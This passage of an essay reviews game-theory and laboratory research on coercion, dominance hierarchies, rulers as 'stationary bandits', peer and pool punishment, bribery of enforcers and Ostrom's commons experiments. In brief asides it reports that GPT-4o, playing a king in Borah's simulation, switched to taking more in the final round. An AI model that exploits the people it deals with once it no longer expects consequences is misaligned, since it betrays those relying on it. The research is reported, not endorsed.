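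Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations of six agents. Agents learned to be consistently aggressive towards some opponents and submissive towards others, which produced a pecking order. The order was arbitrary, since the populations arrived at 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. The others ranked all the agents in a single line.

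Dominance depended on agents recognising their opponents. When Rachum and colleagues randomly replaced the information identifying the opponent, dominance weakened as the errors became more frequent. They also placed trained agents among untrained ones. Two trained agents were enough for four newcomers to reproduce the old ranking among the four positions they had filled, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The trained agents kept playing hawk against any newcomer in a position they had learned to dominate, so a newcomer who did not yield got the lowest reward.

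The subordinate agent yields to avoid a damaging fight, and the dominant one gives it nothing in return. Game theory can easily represent this arrangement. GPT-5's workers similarly yielded to a boss, taking less so that the group's total stayed within its limit.

The hierarchy in Chicken Coop solves a narrower problem than the peasants face. Its agents only contest resources and don't have to produce or conserve anything. Yielding settles the conflict for a subordinate in Chicken Coop, but a peasant who yields leaves more for the king to take. Rachum and colleagues also used only one learning method. In preliminary tests with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then changed places.

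## Can cooperation arise where the strong can simply take?

In the common-pool experiments, a king could seize what the peasants left, but the peasants could not rob each other. Economists have also modelled societies in which anyone can rob anyone weaker, with no law or contract to stop them. Cooperation often fails in these models, but in some it survives because the strongest thief makes stealing unprofitable for everyone else.

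### The jungle and the market

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, built a model of coercion that resembles the standard economic model of a market as closely as possible. The market model starts with what people want and what each of them owns. The jungle model replaces only ownership, with a ranking by strength. Anyone can take anything from a weaker person at no cost, and everybody knows the ranking. In a jungle equilibrium, nobody could do better by taking what a weaker person holds or what nobody holds.

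Suppose three people each want one field, and all of them like the riverside field best, the hillside field next and the dry field least. In a jungle, where the stronger can take from the weaker, the strongest gets the riverside field, the next strongest gets the hillside field and the weakest gets the dry field. Now suppose the fields belong to a landowner who wants only gold, and the three people have 30, 20 and 10 pieces of it, in order of strength. At prices of 25, 15 and 5, each person buys the same field as before, because wealth determines who gets which field in this market, as strength did in the jungle.

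Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a jungle equilibrium always exists and, under common technical assumptions, that it is unique and efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Economists often cite efficiency in defence of markets. In closing remarks of his own, Rubinstein describes asking lecture audiences to imagine an introductory course at the "University of the Jungle", where students would learn to admire coercion for its efficiency. Without recommending the jungle, he argues that approval of either system depends on what one thinks of its starting point, and that a person may have acquired wealth as arbitrarily as strength.

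The parallel assumes that using force in the jungle takes no resources and that people can't form gangs. It also assumes that each person can consume only a limited amount, since otherwise the strongest would take everything. Most seriously, it leaves out decisions about how much to work or how much strength to build. Cox and colleagues' peasants left less in the pool because they expected the king to take it, but people in the jungle can't make that choice.

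The jungle is also not a game in the usual sense. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a chapter also called *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, present it as an account of economic life without prices or strategic deliberation. The jungle model therefore shows that economic theory can describe coercion, but showing that game theory can do so requires a model in which people anticipate what others will do.

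### Weapons or production

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review models in which people divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer published an early form of their main example in 1988. Two people each spend part of their resources on weapons and use the rest to make butter. They then fight over all the butter, and the winner takes it. If they spend G₁ and G₂ on weapons, the first person's chance of winning is, in the simplest version,

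G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)

If two actors have 100 units of resources each, both spend 50 on weapons in equilibrium. They produce 100 units of butter between them, so each can expect 50, half of what each would have had if neither had armed. This loss occurs even if they avoid fighting by dividing the butter in proportion to their chances of winning, because they have already spent the resources on weapons.

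They can't just agree to stay unarmed, because a side with even a tiny arsenal would win all 200 units from an unarmed opponent, and nobody else can enforce the agreement. They arm less if weapons have a weaker effect on the odds. If the formula uses the square roots of G₁ and G₂, for example, each spends only a third of their resources on weapons.

Strength in this model depends on what people choose to spend, and the person who starts with more does not necessarily end up with more:

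| Resources | Butter made from each unit | Spent on weapons | Expected butter | Butter if nobody armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 1 / 1 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| 140 / 60 | 1 / 1 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 140 / 60 |
| 100 / 100 | 4 / 1 | 42 / 83 | 83 / 167 | 400 / 100 |

In the second row, the poorer person spends most of what she has on weapons and the richer person about a third, which makes them equally strong. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because the poorer person gains more from fighting over the other's butter than from making her own. In the last row, the more productive person gives up four units of butter for each weapon, so he gets fewer weapons and ends up with half as much as his rival. Skaperdas (1992) reached a similar result in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, where power falls as the market value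 of a person's resources rises.

The paradox has limits. If the poorer person has less than a third of the richer one's resources, she can't match his arsenal. If he has 160 units and she has 40, she puts everything into weapons and can expect about 49 units of butter to his 61. The outcome may also be unequal if each additional unit of resources produces less butter than the one before.

Skaperdas found that two parties in such models can cooperate even if they meet only once, and that one can dominate the other while they cooperate. If the first few weapons barely changed the odds of winning, both sides might prefer to stay unarmed.

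### A third agent who robs both

In *The Emergence of Enforcement* (2024), Anderlini, Felli and Piccione returned to a fixed ranking by strength but made theft costly. Their game has two stages. Each agent first chooses whether to cooperate, for example by planting wheat, or to prepare for theft, for example by acquiring weapons. Everyone sees these choices. Those who prepared for theft then decide how much to take from weaker agents, while those who cooperated can no longer steal.

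In one example, two agents have 100 units each, or 110 each if both cooperate. The weaker one can't steal. The stronger one does best by taking 80 units from the weaker one. He loses 40 in the process and ends up with 140. That is more than the 110 he would get from cooperation, so he doesn't cooperate, and the weaker agent keeps only 20.

Now add an agent who is stronger than both. The former thief becomes the middle agent. In the equilibrium that Anderlini and colleagues describe, the middle and weakest agents cooperate, the strongest takes 40 from each, and they keep 70 each. The strongest stops there because theft becomes more costly with every unit taken. None of the three gains by departing from this arrangement alone:

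- If the strongest agent cooperated, he could no longer steal, and would lose his profit of 40 (80 taken at a cost of 40).
- If the weakest agent refused to cooperate, the endowments would stay at 100. She would still lose 40, and would end up with 60 instead of 70.
- If the middle agent prepared for theft, he would take 80 from the weakest. The strongest would then take 120 from him and nothing from her. He would have 60 left, from which he must still pay the cost of his own theft.

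Anderlini and colleagues give that cost inconsistently. Taking 80 costs 40 when there are two agents, but 60 in their calculation for the middle agent. The formula behind their example settles the matter. If S is the total an agent steals, sⱼ the amount taken from victim j, and hⱼ the amount that victim has stolen from others, the cost is

S²/320 + Σⱼ sⱼ(160 − hⱼ)/320

Taking 80 from someone who has stolen nothing therefore costs 20 + 40, or 60, and the middle agent ends up with nothing. At a cost of 40 he would have had 20. Either figure is well below 70, so the error doesn't affect the result. Nor does it rescue cooperation between two agents, because the thief there ends up with 120 instead of 140, still more than 110. The formula gives these results:

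| Situation | Strongest agent's profit from theft | Middle agent | Weakest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, if neither could steal | – | 110 | 110 |
| Two agents, with theft | – | 120 | 20 |
| Third agent robs both | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Middle agent steals despite the third | 45 | 0 | 20 |

The result depends on the second term of the formula, which makes it less costly to take from a thief than from an honest person. Apart from the general cost of effort, taking each unit costs half a unit if the target has stolen nothing, but a quarter of a unit if the target has stolen 80. Anderlini and colleagues reason that loot is easier to seize than other wealth.

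The strongest agent's threat to rob a thief is credible even if he does not care about order. If the middle agent stole, robbing him would be the strongest agent's most profitable choice, earning him 45 instead of the 20 he makes when there is no theft. This threat works in a single encounter, whereas reciprocity and models in which repeated play disciplines the enforcers need future meetings to make a threat effective.

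If the arrangement were offered as an exchange, with each of the other two agents giving up 40 for protection, the weakest agent might accept because she keeps 70 instead of 20. The middle agent would refuse, because he had 120 before the strongest agent arrived and has 70 afterwards. Like Moe's robbery victim, he cooperates only because the strongest agent's presence has made every alternative worse.

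The model is nevertheless an ordinary game with self-interested players, and Anderlini and colleagues solve it with standard methods. It is a counterexample to the claim that game theory can't represent coercion or explain where enforcement comes from.

But the order in this model need not be fair. The strongest agent loses the same amount however much of the 80 he takes from each of two honest victims. He could take all of it from the weakest, leaving her with 30 and the middle agent with 110, and neither victim would gain by refusing to cooperate.

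### When enforcement fails

Anderlini and colleagues proved that a cooperative equilibrium of this kind exists for any ranking with one agent above all the others, provided that there are enough agents. Having more agents helps because what a thief loses by stealing depends on the total amount taken, however many people it is taken from. The strongest agent takes 80 in total whether he has two people below him or forty, so each person loses 40 in the first case and 2 in the second. This assumption favours cooperation, since a real ruler can usually collect more from forty farms than from two.

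The model also requires theft to be tempting. If cooperation raised each endowment from 100 to 125, the stronger of two agents would cooperate without any enforcer, because stealing would leave him with only 120. Loot must also be storable, so that a stronger thief can take it in turn. Anderlini and colleagues connect this to work by Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali, who found that growing cereals, which are easier to store and carry than roots and tubers, contributed to the rise of complex hierarchies and states.

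Thieves might also spend their loot on walls and weapons. A successful thief could then be harder to rob than an honest farmer, so the strongest agent would rob the farmer instead, and the middle agent would again have reason to steal. Anderlini and colleagues leave this possibility out because they think such defences would come after the kind of social order they are trying to explain. The omission is reasonable in a model of the first step towards enforcement, but it limits what the model can explain about an established society. Enforcement does not appear in an earlier model of a predatory state by Boaz Moselle and Ben Polak, where robbing a thief is no easier than robbing anyone else.

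Even when every condition holds, the same society can have other equilibria with much more theft. The amount of theft depends on the shape of the ranking. If all the agents stand in a single line, at most two of them steal in any equilibrium. If three in a row stole, then with the costs above, the lowest would take 80, the next would take 120 from him, and the top one would take 140 from the second. The second thief would lose more than he stole, so he would do better to cooperate, because the top agent would then pass over him and rob the lowest thief.

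Theft can be far more common when many people rank directly below the strongest. Suppose he stands above 20 separate pairs, each with a stronger and a weaker partner, and every pair faces the original two-agent problem. Both of these outcomes are equilibria:

| Outcome | Strongest agent's profit | Each stronger partner | Each weaker partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 pairs cooperate | 20 | 108 | 108 | 4,340 |
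| All 20 stronger partners steal | 45 | 114 | 20 | 2,725 |

A lone thief would lose 120 to the strongest agent, but 20 thieves lose only 6 each. Each thief has 114 after that loss and would have only 110 by not stealing, so they all continue. With fewer than 12 pairs, each thief would lose more than 10 and would do better not to steal.

Anderlini and colleagues call the outcome with widespread theft a coordination failure. That term usually suggests that everyone would like to escape the outcome, but in this example only the weaker partners would. The strongest agent and all 20 thieves earn more than they would under cooperation, so the people with the power to change the outcome have no reason to do so, even though society as a whole loses more than a third of its wealth.

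### The bandit who settles down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) proposed a better reason for a strong thief to want order. He had been reading about the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed his territory heavily in the 1920s but also suppressed bandits there and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people under Feng apparently preferred him to the bandits, and Olson asked why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

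Mancur Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything he finds, since whatever he leaves will go to the next one. People who expect this produce little. A bandit who controls a territory and keeps other thieves out can take part of the output every year, and he gets more if people have a reason to produce.

Suppose a territory would produce 100 units a year without taxes, and output falls by 1 unit for every percentage point of tax. A tax of either 20 or 80 per cent brings in 16 units. The most profitable rate is 50 per cent, which brings in 25 units and leaves the subjects with 25. A self-interested ruler chooses that rate. His subjects have far more than they would under roving bandits, but he takes as much as he can without reducing his own income.

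The ruler also pays for public works, though fewer than his subjects would want. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, he receives half of any increase in output. He will build an irrigation channel that costs 10 and adds 30 to output, because he gets 15 back. He won't build one that costs the same but adds only 15, because he would get back only 7.5, even though the territory as a whole would gain.

Rulers who also earn income in the territory take less, because taxes reduce their own earnings. Olson used this reasoning to compare autocrats with equally selfish democratic majorities. In one example, a ruling group that earned a third of the territory's income would do best with a tax of 25 per cent. But a narrow interest group that earns only a tiny part of that income has almost no reason to care how much its demands cost everyone else.

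Olson's ruler suppresses theft by others because it reduces the output he taxes, whereas the strongest agent in Anderlini and colleagues' model does nothing to prevent it and profits when it happens. They differ because theft destroys most production in Olson's account, while in the other model each agent loses only the 10 units that cooperation would have added. Olson's account applies to a ruler who depends on what his subjects produce, so it retains some mutual dependence, even though neither side has agreed to anything.

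It also requires the ruler to expect a long reign. Suppose a farmer's ox is worth 10 units and brings the ruler 2 units of tax a year. A ruler who expects to stay for 20 years gains more by leaving the ox with the farmer, while one who expects to fall within three years gains more by seizing it. Olson argues that a settled ruler with no future to consider becomes a roving bandit again. GPT-4o's king in Borah's simulation made a similar switch in the last round. No court in a ruler's territory can hold him to a promise never to confiscate anything, so his subjects may invest too little even if he means to keep it.

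Olson supports his theory with historical cases chosen to illustrate it, which are weaker evidence than a systematic comparison of regimes. He also makes the sweeping claim that nobody has ever found a large society that obtained a peaceful order by agreement among its members. He thinks small groups can do this because each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit. In a society of a million, a person who works for peace bears the full burden of that work but receives about a millionth of the benefit. Hobbes expected government to begin with an agreement, but in Olson's account it begins when the people best able to organise violence find that they gain more from ruling than from raiding.

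The same reasoning explains why an oppressive ruler can survive. All of his subjects might be better off without him, but each rebel would risk her life for a small share of the benefit. A ruler's survival is therefore poor evidence that his subjects accept his rule.

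## When does punishment sustain cooperation, and who restrains the punishers?

Punishing a cheat raises the same problem as rebelling against one of Olson's rulers, because one person bears the burden and everybody shares the benefit. In experiments, many people punish anyway. A group can also appoint an enforcer, who then needs a reason to punish cheats and a reason not to abuse that power.

### Fining free riders in Zurich

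In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens per round. People could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, and every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each person earned 32. If one person kept all 20 while the others contributed everything, that person earned 44 and the others earned 24 each. If all four kept their tokens, each earned 20.

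In half of the rounds, everyone then saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and two cost 2, but the cost then rose faster, up to 30 tokens for ten points against the same person.

Three points make free riding unprofitable, because they cut the free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 from contributing. If each of the three contributors assigns one point, each pays one token. But each would earn more by keeping that token and letting the other two punish. Economists call it second-order free riding when someone contributes to the project but leaves the punishing to others. Selfish players would never punish, and since they would expect no punishment from each other, they would never contribute either.

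Fehr and Gächter wanted to know whether people would punish when it could bring them no later benefit. In an earlier experiment by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, people could build reputations and did not know when the game would end, so a punisher might hope to profit eventually. In Zurich, everyone knew that each condition lasted ten rounds. Some groups changed at random every round. Others stayed together, but the computer shuffled the list of contributions so that nobody could follow one person's record. The 112 students contributed the following amounts, out of 20 tokens:

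| Groups | Average without punishment | Average with punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The same people played with and without punishment, some in one order and some in the other. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. In the last round of the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of people contributed everything when they could punish each other, and 53 per cent contributed nothing when they could not.

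Most of the punishment fell on people who gave less than the rest of their group. In fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, losing about two-thirds of that round's earnings. When people in these groups were punished after keeping some of their tokens, they contributed more in the next round 89 per cent of the time.

Punishment also cost both the punishers and their targets money, and in the early rounds groups earned less with it than without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20 per cent more by the last round. The changing groups earned more only in the last two rounds. People who expect to deal with each other briefly may therefore cooperate more under punishment but still earn less.

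Some people also punished those who had given more than the average. Drawing on a questionnaire, Fehr and Gächter suggest several reasons, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge. Someone who had been fined might blame the cooperators and punish them in the next round, without knowing who had imposed the fine. This anonymity also protected the punishers, whereas a farmer who fines an upstream neighbour can expect the neighbour to know who did it.

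An exchange model can't explain the punishment in the changing groups, because the punisher almost never met the same people again. Contributions and punishment were similar in a separate test with no chance of meeting again. In a longer version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that free riding made cooperators angry, and angrier the more the free rider had kept. They connect this to an idea from Jack Hirshleifer and the economist Robert Frank that emotions make threats credible, because others can expect an angry person to punish them even when doing so leaves her worse off. Since payoffs in game theory can include such feelings, the result is evidence only against models of selfish players.

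### When one member can hit harder

The Zurich participants all had the same power to punish. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied groups of four in which one member's punishment did more damage than the others' at the same cost. They compared four unequal arrangements with two equal ones, controlling for the average damage members could do, to separate the effect of inequality from the effect of greater total punishing power.

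Suppose that in an equal group, each unit spent on punishment takes 3 units from the target. An unequal group with the same average might have one member who takes 6 and three who take 2. If one person free rides and each of the others spends one unit on punishing them, the free rider loses:

| Free rider | Loss |
|---|---|
| Any member of the equal group | 9 |
| A weak member of the unequal group | 10 |
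| The strong member of the unequal group | 6 |

The strong member has the least to fear, so she may be the first to stop contributing, and the others may then copy her. The group also relies heavily on one person, who may not want to punish anybody. But Nikiforakis and colleagues also saw reasons why inequality might help. A strong member may be able to discipline a free rider alone, and the group doesn't have to work out who should do it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that punishment by a few very powerful actors could be enough to establish a norm.

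In the experiment, unequal groups sustained as much cooperation as equal ones and were just as efficient. The strong members contributed about as much as the weak ones, but punished more and earned more. Everyone received the same share of the common account, so the strong probably earned more because they lost less to punishment by others.

The strong members had a narrower kind of power than the kings in Cox and colleagues' experiment, who kept whatever they took. A strong punisher pays to destroy someone else's earnings and receives none of them, so she has no direct reason to punish people who contribute. The result suggests that a group can sustain cooperation despite unequal power to punish, but it has little bearing on unequal power to seize others' earnings.

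In earlier work that Nikiforakis and colleagues review, cooperation rose steadily as punishment did more damage, and broke down when punishment was too weak. A group whose members can barely hurt each other might therefore gain from admitting one strong punisher, even if she ends up with more than the others.

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports that weak players cooperated more in unequal pairs than in equal ones, while strong players cooperated less. Both types were most likely to cooperate when their partner was strong. In a later experiment, Bone and colleagues found that weak players were also less willing to punish an uncooperative partner in unequal pairs, and strong players more willing. A weak player in a pair has no allies, whereas three weak members of a group of four can do the strong member considerable harm if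 they all punish her. This may be why the strong member's contributions did not drop in groups.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Peer punishment can weaken when everyone cooperates. If nobody cheats, nobody has to punish, so members who would never punish earn the same as members who would, and nobody can tell them apart. The willingness to punish can then fade unnoticed until someone cheats and goes unpunished.

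*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares peer punishment with pool punishment, in which members set up a fund for sanctions before the joint effort begins. Each supporter pays a fee into the fund, and free riders pay a fine, a scheme that Sigmund traces to Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiments. The people in the model tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than reason about which system is best.

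Under pool punishment, everyone owes a fee to an enforcement fund in advance, so it is clear who supports enforcement even when nobody cheats. The fund can then fine people who contribute to the project but skip the fee. Sigmund and colleagues found that pool punishment deals with these second-order free riders better than peer punishment does, which makes it more stable.

That stability costs the group tokens even when nobody cheats. Suppose each player in the Zurich game pays the fund a fee of 2 tokens per round. When everyone contributes and pays the fee, each person earns 30 tokens instead of 32. The fund has to fine anyone who skips the fee more than 2 tokens, because that person keeps the 2 tokens. Over ten rounds without cheating, the fund costs the four players 80 tokens in total, while peer punishment would have cost them nothing.

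If cooperation collapsed, however, each person would earn 20 instead of 32. A fee of 2 is therefore worth paying if cooperation would collapse in more than one round out of six without the fund. People might reasonably do without a fund if they trust each other, but pay for one if they have seen peer punishment break down.

According to Sigmund, both peer and pool punishment emerge only if people can choose to stay out of the joint project. If everyone has to take part and nearly everyone free rides, a lone punisher has to give up income to punish almost the whole population. She earns less than the people around her, so nobody copies her. If people can stay out and live on a modest income instead, they abandon a project full of free riders. A few contributors can then start again and earn more than those outside, and punishers can establish themselves before free riders return in large numbers.

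Sigmund compares the outcome to a social contract that strengthens authorities. The comparison fits farmers who can choose whether to join an irrigation society, but it fits a state much less well because, as Moe objected, the losers usually can't leave.

### An enforcer with something to lose

In a simple model, a punishment fund collects its fines automatically, but a real fund has to employ someone to collect them, who may prefer to take the pay without doing the work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, model enforcers who do their job only if it is in their interest.

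In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, ordinary people can respond to a cheat only by cooperating less in future, which they call community enforcement. Specialised enforcers can also harm the cheat directly, though this lowers their own payoff. An example with a guard on an irrigation channel shows how the two kinds of punishment interact.

Suppose the continuation probability is 0.8, so that on average four more seasons follow the present one. While the farmers cooperate, the channel is worth 3 sacks a season to each farmer and 2 to the guard. If they stop, it is worth nothing to anyone.

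Without a guard, the farmers can threaten to stop cooperating for good if anyone cheats. A cheat would then lose 3 sacks a season for four seasons, or 12 in total. That deters anyone who would gain less than 12 sacks by cheating.

A guard can hurt the cheat now. Suppose that for every sack's worth of effort she spends, the cheat loses k sacks. She has no reason of her own to make that effort, so the farmers tell her they will stop cooperating if she lets a cheat go. She would then lose 2 sacks a season for four seasons, or 8 sacks in total, so she is willing to spend up to 8 sacks' worth of effort on punishing, and the cheat can lose up to 8k sacks. Afterwards everybody goes back to work, including the cheat.

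It might seem that the village could deter more cheating by using both threats at once. Suppose the guard punishes the cheat and the farmers also stop cooperating with probability q. The cheat expects to lose 12q from the breakdown. But the guard now has only a 1 − q chance of keeping her 8 sacks even if she does her duty, so she will spend no more than 8(1 − q). The whole threat is worth

12q + 8k(1 − q)

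This is a weighted average of 12 and 8k, so no mixture can be better than the larger of the two:

| Damage per sack of the guard's effort (k) | Threat from the guard alone | Threat from a breakdown of cooperation | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | Community enforcement |
| 1.5 | 12 | 12 | Either |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | Specialised enforcement |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove a result of this kind for a much more general model. If enforcers are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them alone to punish each breach by an ordinary person, and to do so once. Everyone else keeps cooperating, because stopping would reduce what the enforcers stand to gain from doing their job, and so how much they are willing to punish. If enforcers are ineffective, the community does better to punish breaches by withdrawing cooperation. They conclude that societies with more advanced means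 of enforcement should rely on specialist enforcers, and other societies on the community. The result holds when everyone can see what everyone else does, and under several assumptions about people who see only part of it.

Even when specialists do all the punishing of ordinary people, the community still matters because it at least partly disciplines the specialists. This also answers the worry that every guard needs another guard to watch her. When the guard neglects her duty, nobody has to force the farmers to stop work, because a farmer who kept digging alone would get nothing.

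The answer is less secure if the farmers can talk. Each of them would lose 12 sacks by carrying out the threat, so after a lapse by the guard they would all prefer to give her another chance. If she expects them to forgive her, she has less reason to punish anyone.

### When the enforcer takes bribes

A cheat can also offer the punisher a share of the proceeds. Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, tested this in a laboratory public goods game in which a leader could punish the other players. When players could also bribe the leader, contributions to the public good fell by 25 per cent.

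The payoffs from Zurich help to explain why bribery is tempting. Suppose one of the four members is the leader and another keeps his 20 tokens. He gains 12 tokens compared with full cooperation, while each of the others, including the leader, loses 8. If he pays the leader a bribe of between 8 and 12 tokens, both are better off than if he had contributed. With a bribe of 10, he and the leader earn 34 each and the other two earn 24 each. The group's total drops from 128 to 116.

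When the free rider bribes the leader, both gain from the exchange. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, similarly describes corruption as a competition between cooperation on different scales. An exchange model explains both the bribe and why the two contributors can't count on the leader, because what they give her is worth less to her than what the free rider can offer.

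Stronger institutional punishment usually raises contributions in games without bribery, but Muthukrishna and colleagues found that it lowered them when leaders could take bribes. A likely explanation is that leaders who can punish more severely can demand larger bribes for not punishing. Participants who had grown up in more corrupt societies were also more willing to accept bribes, but this doesn't show that exposure to corruption caused the difference, because people from different countries differ in many other ways.

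Muthukrishna and colleagues tested remedies for corruption and found that they worked in some conditions. Where leaders were weak and economic potential was poor, so that there was less to gain from cooperating, the remedies could reduce contributions even further. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that transparency, a commonly proposed remedy, may do harm in some settings.

Poor returns make bribery more attractive in the Zurich example too. If each token in the project pays every member 0.3 instead of 0.4, a free rider gains 14 and each of the others loses only 6. Any bribe between 6 and 14 then leaves both the free rider and the leader better off, a much wider range than before.

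The reason transparency might backfire is less certain. Contributors who learn that their leader takes bribes may stop contributing, and a weak leader can't make them resume. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, by contrast, people who see that an enforcer has neglected her duty can withdraw something she wants to keep, and her fear of losing it makes her do her duty. Information about the enforcer is likely to help most when the people who receive it can impose that kind of loss on her.

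### The bargain behind the fine

A farmer who pays a fine gets nothing from the guard in return. He obeys because she can hurt him, which works even if they never meet again, so coercion has replaced exchange between them. But the guard acts because the farmers' cooperation brings her 2 sacks a season, so this kind of specialised enforcer still depends on an exchange with the community.

That exchange, like reciprocity between unequal partners, works only if the stronger side has something to lose. The guard in the example stands to lose 8 sacks, which is her income of 2 sacks a season over four more seasons. If she could seize 20 sacks at harvest and leave, losing those 8 would not deter her. The farmers would have to raise her income to 5 sacks a season, making the four seasons worth 20 sacks to her, or find a guard who expected to stay for ten. An enforcer who can do more damage deters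 more cheating, but if the same strength lets her seize more, the community must offer her more to keep her loyal.

Enforcement can also arise without any such bargain. The students in the changing groups in Zurich punished people they would almost certainly never meet again. In Anderlini and colleagues' model, the strongest agent robs thieves because robbing them is profitable. But these punishers don't answer to the people who benefit. Some of the students fined people who had contributed more than their share, and the strongest agent also robs honest people. A community that wants an enforcer only to protect it has to control something the enforcer values and cannot simply take.

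## Can agreement on rules take the place of a ruler?

A group that can't control an enforcer might rely on its members' promises instead. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this in experiments where groups could use promises alone, fines alone, or both. Promises worked much better than Hobbes's remark that "covenants, without the sword, are but words" suggests. But the players were equals, and agreement is harder to reach and keep when some people can ignore it.

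### Eight people and a shared resource

Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, describes the game. Eight people each receive either 10 or 25 tokens a round. A token in a safe investment always pays 5 cents. A token in the shared resource, which stands for something like a fishery, pays less the more heavily the group uses it. If the group puts in X tokens altogether, each of them pays

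23 − 0.25X cents

The group earns the most with 36 tokens in the resource, when each token pays 14 cents. But when a player adds a token, the other seven bear most of the resulting loss. In equilibrium, selfish players put in 8 tokens each, 64 in total, and each token pays only 7 cents. The group then earns 128 cents more than it would from the safe investment alone, which is 39 per cent of the maximum possible gain of 324 cents.

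In some versions the players could leave their screens, sit in a circle and talk. They then made their decisions privately, and nobody enforced what they had agreed. In others they could pay a fee to fine another player. Selfish players would ignore the promises and never pay for a fine, so neither option should have changed anything. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives these results for players with 25 tokens:

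| What the group could do | Share of maximum yield | Share left after fees and fines | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once, with fines set by the experimenters | 85% | 67% | – |
| Talk once, then vote for their own fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

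Ostrom's later book gives lower figures for two of these versions (62 per cent for repeated talk and slightly below zero for the version with neither), but the ranking is similar.

Players who could fine but not talk wasted more on fees and fines than they gained. Talking did more than help players find the best total. When another researcher, Robert Moir, told players the best total, their behaviour changed for only one round. Players who talked also made promises and scolded whoever broke them, without knowing who it was. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and reproaches like this were often enough.

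People kept their promises less well when each could take more. Groups that talked repeatedly reached 99 per cent of the maximum when each person had 10 tokens, but 73 per cent when each had 25. If everyone else keeps to the best plan, a cheat with 10 tokens can lower the payment per token from 14 cents to about 13, while a cheat with 25 can lower it to about 9. Ostrom compares the two cases to farmers cutting trees with handsaws and with chainsaws.

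Groups willing to adopt fines may already have been more cooperative, which would explain part of the high yield under self-chosen fines. Four of six experienced groups adopted them, and the two that did not reached a yield of only 56 per cent and broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield in a similar game, whether or not players could make agreements. Agreements worked significantly better. The evidence that agreement helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that a group also needs fines.

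### Unequal members and absent ones

Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and James Walker repeated the game with four players who had 24 tokens each and four who had 8. Unequal players have more to argue about, because they must agree on how to divide the use of the resource as well as on the total. Even so, Ostrom reports that unequal groups that talked did nearly as well as groups of equals.

When chance decided who got 24 tokens, players put exactly 8 in the resource in 67 per cent of all choices. Since only half the players had small endowments, at least a third of the large holders' choices must have been 8 too. With those choices, they claimed no more of the resource than a small holder could. When people had bought the large endowments at an auction, choices were spread between 6 and 10 tokens. Paying for an advantage may have made people feel entitled to use it, though the spread alone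 doesn't prove this.

The large holders had joined the discussion, and a powerful party may prefer to stay away. Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and Walker tested this by letting only six of the eight players talk:

| Version | Rate of agreement | Yield after talks began |
|---|---|---|
| All eight talk | 95% | 73% |
| Two outsiders, free to use the resource as they like | 31% | 6% |
| Two outsiders, limited to between 4 and 12 tokens each | 98% | 80% |

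With unlimited outsiders, agreements were rare and the six broke half of those they made. They saw only the group's total use, so any of them could overuse the resource and let the outsiders take the blame. Limiting the outsiders restored cooperation, even though the outsiders still used and earned more than the six. The boss in Borah's simulation differed from the king in the same way, because there was a limit to what a boss could take and workers could plan around it. But each version with outsiders had only three groups, and those with limited outsiders were already doing better before anyone talked, so the limit may have helped less than it appears.

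### Why upstream farmers share water

Ostrom and Gardner object to the view that people who share a resource are stuck in Hobbes's state of nature until a government takes over. They attribute agreement between upstream and downstream farmers to the work of maintaining the channel. *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas* describes laboratory experiments in which participants, like the farmers, decide first how much to invest in the infrastructure and then how much to extract.

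An example shows why upkeep matters. Suppose an upstream farmer who repairs the channel alone spends effort worth 20 and gets water worth 60, all of which she uses. If a downstream farmer also contributes 20, the channel carries water worth 100. He won't work for nothing, so she offers him a share. Nash's rule splits the gain equally, giving her water worth 70 and him water worth 30:

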